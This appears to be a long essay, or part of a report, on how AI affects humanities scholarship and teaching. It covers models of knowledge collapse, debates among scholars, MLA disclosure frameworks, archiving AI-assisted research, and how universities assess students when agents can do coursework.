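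Professional scholarship also violates the assumption that public knowledge is only a by-product. Universities pay and promote historians for publishing, so much of their private reward comes from adding to public knowledge. The model therefore describes students and general readers better than professors. A first-year essay on Ballard adds almost nothing to what historians know, and the harm from delegating it would come years later, if fewer students became capable scholars, teachers or readers. Employers also use degrees and publications as signals of ability, which complicates matters further, because people who are rewarded for papers will keep producing them whether or not anyone learns from the writing.

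The model treats effort only as something people want to avoid. But many people read novels or learn Greek because they enjoy it, and AI does not take that enjoyment away. If enough scholars are like this, the elasticity for the humanities could be low and the collapse unlikely. Still, a student who loves history may delegate the parts she finds dull, such as ticking off two decades of washing entries, which is the kind of work that led to Ulrich's argument.

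Interpretation is the hardest thing to fit into the model, because the model scores every estimate by its distance from a true value. A community could know the dates and facts of the Cuban missile crisis more precisely than ever while losing interest in arguing about its causes, and X would not fall.

### AI that combines everyone's views

In another model, AI summarizes what people already believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the statistician Morris DeGroot's standard model of social learning. Each person begins with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity, and in every period adopts a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The paper defines the learning gap as the difference between this shared belief and the average of all the original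 evidence.

They then add an AI that trains on people's beliefs and gives everyone its answer. If m is the weighted average of the beliefs it trains on, its next answer is

a(next) = ρ · a + (1 − ρ) · m

A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly and follows current opinion closely. Each person mixes the AI's answer with the beliefs of those around her, so the AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

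Suppose, as another invented example, that 200 historians belong to one school and 100 to another, and that historians are four times as likely to be in touch with a member of their own school as with one of the other. If all the evidence counted equally, the larger school's evidence would have a weight of 67 per cent in the final view. Because members mostly listen to one another, its weight is 75 per cent. If everyone then relies on an AI for half of their view, with ρ at 0.5, and the AI trains on the two schools in proportion to their size, the larger school's weight falls to 69 per cent, which is closer to equal weighting of the evidence. If 90 per cent of the training weight is on the larger school, perhaps because it publishes more in English, its weight rises to 85 per cent.

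AI can therefore correct the effects of talking mainly to one's own side, but only if its makers choose the training weights well, which requires knowing how separate the groups are and how much each relies on AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show that when the groups are far enough apart and the AI updates too quickly, no set of weights reliably helps across the plausible range of conditions. Giving the minority extra weight is not a reliable solution either. When people rely only lightly on AI, it helps if the groups are moderately separate, but makes things worse if they are well mixed or almost completely separate.

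In the model, several specialised systems do better than one general system. If each learns from people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, learning improves on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single system that uses the same weights for everything makes learning worse on at least one topic. For the humanities, this supports tools such as Princeton's models for medieval fragments and premodern Chinese books, provided that specialists keep producing the material used to train them. The comparison assumes that someone already knows who knows most about each topic, and scholars often disagree about that.

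The same feedback may also narrow the range of views. An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used "knowledge collapse" in this different sense. Language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data, so people who rely on them repeatedly could lose sight of unusual ideas even if everyone went on studying. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) models what happens when AI also loses diversity and accuracy by training on its own output. People in the model can do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing. The effect on welfare depends on how strong their reasons were for doing the work without AI and how badly the AI deteriorates.

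For a historian, the learning gap is an odd measure of success. It is zero when everyone holds the same belief and that belief weighs every piece of evidence correctly. If two schools kept disagreeing about why rural households in New England changed, and kept finding new documents to prove each other wrong, their disagreement could not count as an achievement in the model.

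## Scholars' arguments about what would be lost or gained

In that model, a lasting disagreement between historians counts as a failure to learn, but whether it is one depends on what scholarship is for. People who write about AI and the humanities disagree about that, so they can agree about what AI does well and still disagree about whether to hand work over to it.

### Getting more of the truth

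The critic Henry Oliver (2026) opens *AI and the future of the humanities* with his doubts about a claim he had read, that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside the work of Adam Smith. He could have worked through primary texts or looked for scholarship based on them. Instead he spent about 45 minutes questioning the AI models Claude and GPT-6 Astra, moving on to other thinkers and to *Sense and Sensibility*. He came away a little depressed, because it seemed inevitable that such models would dominate this kind of work.

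People often defend the humanities by saying that readers want to know what other people think, and Oliver partly agrees. But when he asks how the phrase "self-command" was used between 1750 and 1800, he also just wants the truth. If AI can find more of it than people can, he argues, scholars who refuse to use AI are choosing to know less, and he wonders how long they can keep refusing. Lack of time adds to the pressure to use AI. The phrase was a side issue for Oliver, and every scholar has dozens of side issues, each of which could take days away from her main project.

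Oliver therefore expects less scholarship and more criticism. He thinks finding out what people said will be hard to justify economically unless it serves a larger judgement. He would use AI as an index, concordance and guide, and says he looks at more scholarly papers when he asks Claude. He also wants libraries to digitise collections such as the Nelson papers, so that an ambitious teenager in Newcastle can read them. He objects to protecting scholars by keeping archives out of the models' training data. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a forum in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Rebecca Lowe makes a similar argument about the general public. She hopes AI will raise the baseline of general knowledge, and thinks even a small rise would be worthwhile.

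The weak point in Oliver's argument is the idea that finding facts and interpreting them are separate jobs. Somebody has to decide which books count as moral writing, and whether a preacher who recommends governing the passions is discussing self-command under another name. An agent that answers the question has made those decisions, and a reader who wanted only the answer may not notice them. Ulrich's laundry counts were also factual, and they led to an argument because she did the adding up herself. If new interpretations often start this way, critics who delegate fact-finding to agents will produce fewer of them.

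Oliver doesn't report what the AI models told him about self-command, so his example is better evidence that their answers are quick and persuasive than that they are true. He also reasons as one reader with a side question. If everyone reasoned the same way, fewer people would have the knowledge to judge the answers, which is how knowledge collapse begins in the economic models.

Specialists could test his claim about truth by writing a hundred side questions like his, answering them from primary texts, and counting how often agents were wrong or left out important counter-examples. A high error rate would show that the argument fails for the models tested, though perhaps not for their successors. A more damaging finding would be that historians who delegated their fact-finding for several years came up with fewer new interpretations than similar colleagues who did their own, because more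 accurate models wouldn't solve that problem.

### Understanding it for oneself

D. Graham Burnett, a historian of science at Princeton, is at least as impressed by AI as Oliver is. In *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Burnett (2025) describes sitting through a hard-to-follow lecture on an illuminated manuscript and learning more from ChatGPT than from the eminent speaker. He also gave NotebookLM, a Google tool, the 900 pages of readings for his course on the history of attention, and it turned them into a 32-minute podcast. He thought the podcast deserved an A-minus, but raised the grade to an A when its two synthetic hosts linked Kant's account of the sublime to a Volvo advertisement.

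Burnett concludes that AI will soon be able to write endless books like those on his shelves, and asks whether anyone will want to read them. In his view, the point of the humanities was always the work of understanding, not producing such books. That work includes asking how to live and how to face death, questions that no number of published findings can answer for a person.

Two philosophers who were not writing about AI help explain why nobody could do that work for someone else. R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Idea of History*, published in 1946 after his death, that historians know past actions by rethinking the thoughts behind them. In his example, a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict has to translate the words, but also see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider what else he might have done, and work through the reasons for choosing this course. Collingwood dismissed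 as "scissors-and-paste" history that only selects and combines the statements of authorities. By his standard, a historian who accepts an agent's memo is only relying on another authority.

The moral philosopher Alison Hills distinguished knowing that something is true from understanding why in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her so may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Hills described understanding as a set of abilities, which are to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case that nobody has explained to you.

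Hills was writing about ethics, but her test also applies to history. Suppose a student learns from a memo that Ballard mentioned the washing less often when somebody else was there to do it. The student now knows why the counts vary. If she also understands the explanation, she can notice that the entries about brewing stop in another woman's diary and think to ask who had moved into the house. She can also say what evidence would make that explanation unlikely. *Penn working group publishes white paper about AI use in classrooms* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026) reports that scholars at the University of Pennsylvania have compared reading an AI summary to asking a roommate what a work is about. The roommate may be right, but the person asking still can't do anything on Hills's list beyond repeating the answer.

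The obvious reply is that books and lectures are other people's words too. A student can understand Ulrich's argument without spending eight years with the diary, and if she can learn it from Ulrich's article, she could presumably learn it from an AI system that explains it well. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd argued in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that people can get at least the easier kinds of understanding by being told. Hills objects to taking a conclusion on trust but accepts that advice can guide a person's own thinking, so her argument counts against outsourcing use and hardly applies to tutoring use. Burnett's questions to ChatGPT during the lecture were tutoring use, and he seems to have understood the manuscript better for asking them.

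Collingwood's account also covers only part of what historians do. Ulrich found that Ballard's diary mentions the washing less when her daughters do it. Ballard probably never noticed this pattern, so there was probably no past thought for Ulrich to rethink. An agent could find such patterns without understanding anyone.

Others base the case for understanding on what writing feels like. In *AI Virtue*, the literary scholar Alan Liu (2026) discusses an essay by the poet Meghan O'Rourke, who asks whether students who have never struggled to write a clear sentence will notice what is missing from a chatbot's shallow reply. Liu admires the essay but objects that it treats a whole generation as a collection of individual sensibilities like O'Rourke's. A society also depends on shared norms, and a writer's memory of her own satisfaction is a poor guide to which norms it needs.

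An experiment on reading a whole book could test Hills's list by asking every student at the end to explain an unfamiliar diary. If students who had received only an agent's memo explained it as well as those who had read the book, that would be evidence against the claim that understanding requires doing the reading oneself. The Middlebury test did not ask students to explain a new case. No experiment could settle Burnett's further claim that understanding matters more than a larger stock of true statements, because that is a judgement about value.

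### The same complaint about every tool

People who expect AI to resemble earlier tools often begin with Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory and wit. The king replied that it would make people forgetful, because they would rely on written marks instead of remembering for themselves. They would seem to know everything but have only "the show of wisdom without the reality". Alan Liu notes that someone could easily address the same speech to ChatGPT.

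One retort is that the complaint has survived only because Plato wrote it down. Liu has a more useful reply, taken from Michael Clanchy's history of writing in medieval England. People took centuries to develop the practices, institutions and laws that let them trust documents. Only then could they judge writing by standards other than memory, such as whether a text was precise and could be reproduced. If AI follows the same course, today's complaints describe a period before anyone has worked out how to check and use it. Liu expects this to take less time than it did with writing, and cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that effective use of AI will lag its invention by a decade or more.

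Computational work on texts gives this argument more recent support. Karjus proposes that researchers treat a model's labels much as they would a research assistant's. *Reframing AI with the Digital Humanities* (2024) describes AI as code with a long history, so scholars already have years of practice in analysing its ethics and social effects. In the forum by Mounk and colleagues, Narayanan recalls that his schoolteachers in India made him use logarithm tables long after calculators were normal elsewhere, in the mistaken belief that the laborious work taught him something. He thinks universities should keep the essential skills and stop insisting on the incidental ones.

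A website that the historian Chris Parsons built with Claude is a good example of continuity. The historian Dan Cohen (2026) describes it in *Reader Responses, Summer 2026*. The site brings together the reports that Jesuit missionaries in what is now Canada sent to Paris between 1632 and 1672. Readers can move between the page image, a transcription and a version in modern French. The site also has the first thorough index of the Wendat people whom the missionaries mention. Editions and indexes are among the oldest tools in the humanities, and this site makes the original easier to read.

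Matthew Kirschenbaum, who studies the history of writing technology, titled his contribution to the same Chronicle forum "We Haven't Been Here Before". He points out that AI can now adequately substitute for most of the writing people do for a salary or a grade. The writing that the king objected to could store an argument but couldn't read or compose one.

The king may also have been right. Most people today cannot recite a long poem, and they seldom mind, because they judge themselves by the standards of a literate culture. The history of writing is therefore good evidence that people get used to such losses, but weaker evidence that they lose nothing important. It is no evidence of how people who valued the older skill felt during the centuries of adjustment.

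The continuity argument's comparison with calculators would fail if students who used AI for several years, in courses where teachers set sensible rules as they did in the calculator studies, still became worse readers and writers than similar students who did not use it.

### Protecting the practice

In September 2026 the Department of English and Creative Writing at Kenyon College, in Ohio, asked its students not to use generative AI for reading, writing, peer review or workshops unless their instructor gives explicit permission. The request covers predictive text and Grammarly. The department also asked them not to upload classmates' work, teaching materials or assigned texts to a chatbot. The faculty say they don't use AI to prepare teaching materials or assess students either. The department has not banned AI outright.

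The department gives four independent reasons. It argues that AI reduces students' ability to develop their own ideas and to make use of uncertainty. It also sees writing as a way of thinking and of being in the world, which AI turns into a mere product. Its third reason concerns the trust that small classes depend on. Finally, it says that companies built the models on stolen creative work, including work by most of its own members, who neither consented nor were paid.

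The argument from trust is a reason a department might act instead of leaving the choice to each student. A workshop works because twelve people give one another's drafts an hour of careful attention. If a chatbot wrote some of the drafts, everyone else spends that hour on text that no classmate struggled over, and soon they will read less carefully. One student who writes unaided can't prevent this by herself.

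The writing scholars Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes go further. They lead a movement called Refuse AI, which, according to *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, holds that AI makes language more uniform and erases minority cultures, and that these faults are built into the technology. Jared Henderson, in *The Future of the Humanities Looks Like Monasteries*, compares the humanities' future to religious communities that preserve a way of life apart from the world. Views at Kenyon vary. The literary scholar Katherine Elkins directs a programme there on AI, humanities and society, and in *A(I) University in Ruins* she set out to reassure colleagues that their field would be okay.

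Oliver's essay contains the best reply to the monastery. He says scholars could form a "human only" group, but its work would go out of date much faster than everyone else's, and its members would still rely on AI indirectly, as riders in the railway age fed their horses oats that came by train. Going out of date is a serious problem for a literary historian, whose dates and attributions other people can correct. It matters much less to a poet, because a poem doesn't become obsolete when somebody writes another one faster. Kenyon's department teaches both subjects, and its statement is more persuasive about creative writing than about research.

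In *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), a writing teacher who builds AI into assignments argues that if students could opt out of AI in any course, courses designed around it would become chaotic to teach. Excluding Grammarly also disadvantages students who write in a second language, who may depend on such tools to have their ideas judged fairly.

Evidence could overturn some of Kenyon's reasons. If students who had used AI freely for four years wrote as well unaided as those who had abstained, the argument about learning would fail. Licences that paid authors would answer much of the complaint about theft. But no finding could show that people are wrong to value writing a story themselves.

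### The MLA's framework

The Modern Language Association, the main American body for scholars of language and literature, has members in all of these camps. In 2026 it published *AI and the Humanities: A Framework for Language and Literary Scholarship*, written by a working group. According to the MLA's *Research Working Group* page, the group's task was to identify principles that can guide policies on humanities researchers' use of AI. Seven of the group's members had already criticised corporate AI research for engaging so little with the humanities, in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), which they wrote with one other scholar.

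The framework follows the MLA's *Initial Guidance for Evaluating the Use of AI in Scholarship and Creativity* (2024), which addressed authors and peer reviewers. It concentrates on how scholars should discuss and report AI use. The MLA's *Webinar* (2026), an invitation to a June event, lists what participants could expect to take away: a shared vocabulary for their concerns, disclosure conventions to try in their own publications, and a method for continuing the discussion as the technology changes. The framework also includes scenarios for participants to practice with.

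The framework, as far as it takes a side, favors informed engagement. It accepts that some scholars will use AI and asks them to do so openly and give their reasons. In *New Publication*, Leonardo Flores, who co-chaired the group, calls his stance critical but pragmatic. He believes that scholars must learn to use AI responsibly and should keep pressing its makers to do better. He asks people who reject AI completely to think about how scholars talk to one another about it. The framework is closest to the view that AI is a tool that needs norms. Someone who regards the models as stolen goods would find better disclosure irrelevant.

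Disclosure is useful even to people who otherwise disagree. Oliver would want to know how a scholar reached a claim so that he could check it, Burnett might ask whether the scholar had understood it, and a member of Refuse AI could decide not to read the work. The MLA Style Center's *Beyond Citation* (2025) advises authors to acknowledge substantive uses of AI so that readers can tell which work is the AI's and which is the person's. This is hard to show when the author has used an agent, because the two may have taken turns at every step.

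Scholars are still some way from agreeing on rules for using AI. Deal's *Linguists don't agree about AI* (2026) lists uses that divide her colleagues, from putting AI-generated text in papers and recommendation letters to using chatbots to find references or learn about a topic. Some people who strongly favour AI disputed even that linguists disagreed. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of researchers surveyed were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Palfrey's *Academic Writing and AI* (2026) reports that the provost of Dartmouth College resigned in late October after critics said that he had relied too heavily on AI in recent publications and had not properly disclosed it. The provost denies the allegations and says that he had no adequate opportunity to respond.

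The framework's approach would look doubtful if journals adopted its conventions and authors still did not disclose their use of AI. That is a real possibility as long as readers think less of work whose authors admit to using it.

### What libraries would need to keep

Even with an honest disclosure, later readers may be unable to find out how a scholar reached her conclusions. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) uses the example of Claude Science, an Anthropic app that connects a model to journals, databases, computing power and files of instructions called skills. The app can also run assistants, including one that checks for errors such as invented citations. Historians are building a similar tool for their own field.

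Libraries know how to keep an article and, increasingly, its data, but Cohen explains why the work behind an AI-assisted article is harder to keep. The model is enormous, keeps changing and may not be available to download. Even if it were kept, it would give slightly different answers to the same request. Claude has given Cohen different lists of articles for identical searches. Several agents may also work in parallel for hours, and a list of the databases they could reach doesn't show which documents they read. Librarians usually preserve old software by imitating the original machine or converting files to new formats, and Cohen doubts that either will work for large models. He thinks it might be impossible to recreate a scholar's workbench after five years, let alone fifty.

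Some of this is easy to save. Skills are short text files, and Claude Science already stores the code, the conversation and a plain description of what the software did. Cohen proposes that an agent, which he calls The Librarian, compile such records into a file that a university could keep with the article or book.

Cohen quotes his friend Tom Scheinfeldt, who replied that the scholarly record has always been incomplete, leaving out wives, students and assistants who did uncredited work, and skills that nobody wrote down. James Joule's contemporaries couldn't reproduce his experiment on heat because they lacked the manual skill he had learned as a brewer. Scheinfeldt adds that a retired model is no more inaccessible than a dead scientist.

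This reply is fair when readers can check a claim without knowing how its author found it. Most claims in history can be checked this way, because a footnote leads to a document whatever tool located it. Anyone can go back to Ballard's diary and count its entries about washing. The reply is weaker for claims that depend on what a search did not find. If a historian writes that nobody before Smith made much of self-command, a reader needs to know which books the agent opened, how it searched them and what it set aside. Human scholars seldom record this either, and Keith Thomas's envelopes would not have shown which books he had skimmed and rejected. An agent that kept a complete log of its searches would leave a better record than he did, provided that the log showed what it had actually read and a library could still open the file.

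## Teaching and assessment when agents can do the coursework

Teachers see a student's finished essay but not how she arrived at it, so they already have the problem that Cohen foresees for future readers of AI-assisted scholarship. Humanities courses have long relied on essays that students write alone over days or weeks. Writing them taught students to think about a subject, and the finished essays showed teachers whether they had done so, because it was hard to write a good essay without understanding the material.

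*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates that the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned in December 2025. In the poll, 94 per cent said they had used AI to prepare assessed work, up from 89 per cent a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Much of this use was tutoring. At some point, 61 per cent had asked AI to explain a concept and 49 per cent to summarise an article. A quarter had put AI-generated text in their work after editing it, and 12 per cent had put it in directly, up from 3 per cent in 2024. These figures count students, so they don't show how many essays contain AI text.

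Only 25 per cent of arts and humanities students thought that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42 per cent of all students.

In the United States, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a report on AI in teaching in August (MIT, 2026). It includes a survey of about 8,200 students and staff, of whom about 40 per cent used generative AI often or very often. In a smaller survey by the student newspaper, 46 per cent of 659 undergraduates used it every day, and more than half had used it to complete coursework. Students at a technical university may not be typical, but those who will soon arrive at other universities also use AI. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) reports that only about three in ten schools have rules for it.

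An invented example shows how this affects an essay's value as evidence. Suppose half of a class understands the material on Ballard's diary. Without AI, 80 per cent of the students who understand it write a good essay, as do 20 per cent of those who don't. A teacher who reads a good essay can be 80 per cent sure that its author understands the material. Now suppose half of the students who don't understand it use an agent that always writes a good essay. The teacher can then be only 57 per cent sure. If the whole class uses the agent, every essay is good and the teacher can be only 50 per cent sure, the same as before she read any of them.

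### Agents inside the course website

A student with an agent no longer has to copy her assignments into a chatbot. According to *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (California Virtual Campus, 2025), teachers at the state's community colleges reported that agents could log in to a course website as the student, find out what was due, and complete quizzes, discussion posts and assignments. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin, points out that the student doesn't even need to know what the assignment was about.

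Mills and Kirschenbaum belong to the task force that drafted the Modern Language Association's statement on AI agents, which its Executive Council issued in October 2025. Academic Freedom on the Line's *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue* quotes two demands from the statement. Teachers, including those in the humanities, should take part in every decision to choose, buy or introduce educational technology. Lawmakers, the makers of course websites and the companies that sell agents should cooperate so that universities have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". The statement also warns of a loop in which AI sets an assignment, an agent submits the answer and AI marks it.

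In MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Kirschenbaum says he saw overwhelmingly positive responses from educators, and a lot of anger about the technology. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, was less alarmed. He argued that if AI did all the routine work, only the human contribution would distinguish one student's work from another's, and teachers could grade that. But teachers usually can't see that contribution in a finished essay.

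The companies' replies to the second demand have been discouraging. Instructure, which makes the widely used course website Canvas, told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and has no control over software on a student's own device. Anthology, another maker of such websites, likewise says in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* that vendors can't detect agents on their own. Teachers have had little success with the first demand either. In a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three-quarters of respondents said that administrators led the discussion of AI with little meaningful input from anyone else. Four in five said they had to use their university's course website.

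Some developers welcome the disruption. Advait Paliwal, who co-created Einstein, an agent that offered to attend lectures and write papers for students, said in 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that cars had freed horses from pulling carriages. Kirschenbaum partly agrees, saying that universities came to treat a degree as a transaction and that software can now carry out the student's side of it. Mills worries most about people who can study only online because they work full time or are raising families. If employers stop trusting online courses, those students lose the most, including the ones who did all the work themselves.

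### The MIT committee

MIT's chancellor, provost and faculty chair set up the committee in January 2026. They asked it to assess how people at MIT use AI, identify innovations in teaching and assessment, and propose a policy. Its members included undergraduates, doctoral students, librarians and professors from every school. They met weekly for a term, held listening sessions and ran a survey of their own, which drew 1,632 responses, a response rate of 12 per cent. (They wrote the report without AI but used ChatGPT to look for repetition in early drafts.)

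The committee concluded that AI can give a reasonable answer to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including essays. Problem sets, take-home exams and long papers therefore lose value as tests and as practice. Instructors described fewer students at office hours and fewer contributions to online discussions, and the committee heard anecdotally that study groups were shrinking. In the newspaper's survey, 90 per cent of undergraduates were concerned about relying on AI too much, and 67 per cent were very concerned. In the large survey, 40 per cent of undergraduates felt that AI made them more replaceable, and 34 per cent felt that it made them more capable.

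The committee mainly recommends that instructors decide afresh what students should be able to do by the end of each course, and only then choose assignments and rules for AI. It favours assessing students through oral exams, portfolios built up over a term, and work done at home followed by a conversation in class. It admits that this requires more teaching assistants and rooms, and perhaps smaller classes. It also wants every course to include regular work with other people. It opposes capping the number of top grades, because fiercer competition would make students more tempted to use AI.

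The committee rejected a single rule for all courses. Instructors would instead choose from four policies, explain the choice, and apply it to a whole course or one assignment:

| Policy | Best suited to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any use allowed | Courses that test students in class without AI | Students may skip the practice |
| Support only, such as explanations or editing | Courses built on independent work | People disagree about what counts as support |
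| Use required | Learning to work with AI or criticise its output | Some students object to using AI |
| No use | (none given) | Almost impossible to enforce outside class |

The committee expected the second policy to suit many courses. It also recommended that instructors disclose to students their own use of AI to prepare material or give feedback, because students resented teachers who used AI this way while restricting students' use of it.

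Students told the committee that the rules were unclear and varied from one instructor to the next, but not all of the report's figures fit that account. In the large survey, 72 per cent of undergraduates said MIT had given them adequate guidance, and in the newspaper's survey, 75 per cent said they understood what teachers expected. Students may find each course's rule clear enough and still be puzzled that the rules differ. The committee's advice on assessment also rests on what instructors and students told it, so the report is good evidence that the old assignments are failing at MIT but weaker evidence that the new ones would work.

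### AI-free courses at Penn

A group of humanities scholars at the University of Pennsylvania had reached a similar diagnosis eight months earlier and proposed a firmer remedy. The group formed in spring 2025 and spent the autumn writing *High Standards for Critical Reading, Writing and Research in the Age of AI*, according to Price Lab's *Critical Approaches to AI Working Group Releases Whitepaper*. The Daily Pennsylvanian reports that the white paper warns of "shallower knowledge" and "skill atrophy". Emily Hammer, a professor in the group, fears that students will lose fundamental skills, with consequences well beyond the university. The term "atrophy" doesn't fit most first-year students, who have yet to acquire those skills.

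The group suggests a traffic-light system, in which green courses allow broad use of AI and red ones prohibit it. JD Porter, who helped launch the group, says it isn't viable to leave prevention to individual instructors and students, and wants policies that require AI-free coursework across the university. A common rule would help a teacher whose red course competes with easier green ones. But the MIT committee's objection applies to a common rule too, since nobody can see what students do at home. The University of Missouri System advises its teachers that there is no "tech fix" and that, unless someone supervises the work, students will decide for themselves whether to use AI. Students in a red course would therefore need to do much of their reading and writing in class.

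### What detection software gets wrong

Universities hoped to avoid that expense by using software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The MIT committee found that some of these tools are reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI. But they are unlikely to detect that a student used AI to outline a paper or edit one section, as many students do. They may also wrongly flag writing by neurodivergent students or non-native English speakers as AI-written.

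Small error rates matter when a university checks thousands of essays. Suppose that AI wrote 600 of 5,000 essays, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 480 essays correctly and 44 wrongly, so 8 per cent of the accused students are innocent. If some students then start using programs that disguise AI text, and the detector catches only 20 per cent of the AI essays, it flags 120 correctly and still 44 wrongly, so 27 per cent of the accused are innocent.

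The body that hears misconduct cases at MIT doesn't treat a detector's result as sufficient evidence, and the committee advises instructors not to rely on detectors at all. Detectors also affect students whom nobody accuses. In the British poll, 42 per cent said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. One student who had never used AI for an assignment described a "constant worry" about detection. Another avoided certain words in essays in case they looked AI-generated, as some scholars seem to have done with "delve".

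### Four replacements for the unsupervised essay

In the same poll, 65 per cent of students said that their university had changed assessment a lot in response to AI. The replacements differ in what they measure and what they cost. The hours below are rough assumptions for a course of 60 students, and leave out the marking of written work:

| | What it measures | Extra staff time | Whom it disadvantages |
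|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised handwritten essay | Knowledge and argument in three hours, with little revision | 6 hours (two supervisors) | Online students, working adults, some disabled students, slow writers |
| Oral exam of 20 minutes, plus 10 for notes | Whether a student can explain and extend an argument | 60 hours (two examiners) | Anxious speakers, people working in a second language |
| Staged drafts with three 15-minute meetings | How an argument develops | 45 hours | Students with jobs or long journeys |
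| Permitted use with disclosure | What student and AI can do together | 5 hours (five minutes per statement) | Honest students, and those who can't pay for the best AI |

Supervised exams are cheap, and the ALEKS mathematics records show how much difference supervision makes. Remote supervision is a poor substitute. The MIT committee found that the current browsers that lock a student's computer during a test are buggy and feel like surveillance. California Virtual Campus warns that returning to handwritten or in-person exams would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and people who rely on online courses. These are largely the students Mills wants to protect from agents, so a college can harm them either by doing nothing or by requiring in-person tests.

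An oral exam comes closest to testing understanding as Hills describes it. An examiner can ask a student who has written about Ballard's laundry what she would expect to find in the diary of a woman without daughters, and the student has to work it out on the spot. But a twenty-minute exam also tests nerve and fluency. Two examiners may judge the same hesitation differently, and unlike the marker of an anonymous script, they know whose work they are judging. An MIT instructor who trains mediators said that students practised speaking much more when they could practise with an AI coach, without the awkwardness of an audience. Other departments could use AI coaches to prepare students for oral exams.

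Staged work gives teachers several chances to see a student think. The Canadian Historical Association describes a history course in which students pitched their research plans to the class, as if to a funding committee, instead of writing a proposal. They also came to office hours regularly to test their claims and wrote to professors and archivists for advice. The MIT committee suggests handwritten first drafts in class and software that records each version of a text, which could show that a student had finished several hours' work in a few minutes. An agent can write drafts as easily as a final version, so the meetings are better evidence than the drafts. Staging also favours students who plan everything first and can hand in an outline in week three. A student who works as Ulrich does, discovering the argument while writing, would have to invent an outline and then abandon it.

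Disclosure takes the least effort, but it depends on honesty, and neither students nor scholars have reliably admitted to using AI. Students also have unequal access to AI tools. At MIT, some can pay $200 a month or more for the most capable systems, while the university's own platform gives each person up to $30 of credit. In Britain, 59 per cent of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Disclosure suits assignments meant partly to teach students to use AI well, because what the student and the AI produce together is then the right thing to mark.

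A sensible course would combine these methods, for example with one exam, one essay and a short conversation about the essay. Ten-minute conversations with 60 students would take one examiner 10 hours, which a department might be able to staff, but 300 students would take 50 hours.

### AI as the marker

Teachers who lack those hours could have AI mark the essays instead. In a statement, the MLA (2026) accepts that generative AI may have some use in assessment but strongly opposes it as the primary means of assessing student writing, and says it should never be the only means of grading an essay. The MLA argues that teachers learn how students think by responding to what they write. It also insists that universities must not use AI marking to justify larger classes or heavier teaching loads.

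MLA's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* explains that the drafters wanted to give colleagues something to show administrators who press them to use AI for efficiency. The drafters fear a "dead classroom" in which students' bots write for professors' bots. The piece also concedes that many assignments that once worked no longer do, and announces a framework for designing new ones.

Others would have AI comment on students' drafts but leave the last reading to a person. PAIRR, a project at the University of California, Davis, gives students AI feedback on their drafts, and its organisers tell students about their own serious concerns with the technology. The MIT committee suggests giving students an AI grader along with the assignment so that they can check their own drafts, instead of using it to set the final grade.

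Teachers' own use of AI can also affect students. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that it can undermine learning. Students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. Some MIT students raised a similar concern with the committee, asking why they should come to class if the teacher was only going to give an AI-generated lecture.

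### Delegating the clerical work

In *How AI Saved One Professor from Drudgery*, the historian Guldi (2026) argues for a different kind of delegation. When she began teaching twenty years ago, preparing a course meant reading and deciding which texts belonged together. Now she can spend eighty hours in Canvas before the first class, uploading files, repairing links and moving deadlines around holidays. Canvas can copy last year's course, but it doesn't account for how Labor Day affects a Tuesday class.

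This year Guldi gave an AI system the file in which Canvas stores a whole course. It listed the readings, assignments and links, compared the dates with her syllabus and the university calendar, and found places where a reading had moved but its discussion page had not. It could also use her lecture notes and student evaluations. She spent about twenty hours coaching it. It mixed up the university's calendar and the course's, and it kept obsolete instructions because they were in an old file. She also had to teach it not to replace a reading she had chosen with a more convenient one. To correct it, she had to explain what each assignment was for, such as moving students from reading texts to interpreting data to making an argument. She found this better work than clicking through menus, because it made her state ideas about the course that she had never written down.

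This is one enthusiastic professor's account, and her work in computational history equipped her well to supervise the software. Her example is still a fair reply to the view that all delegation is a loss. Moving a deadline taught Guldi nothing about history, and an error in a date is easy to check, unlike an error in an interpretation. The line between clerical and intellectual work is not always so clear, since the AI also helped her ask whether the course should keep its structure, but she made the decisions.

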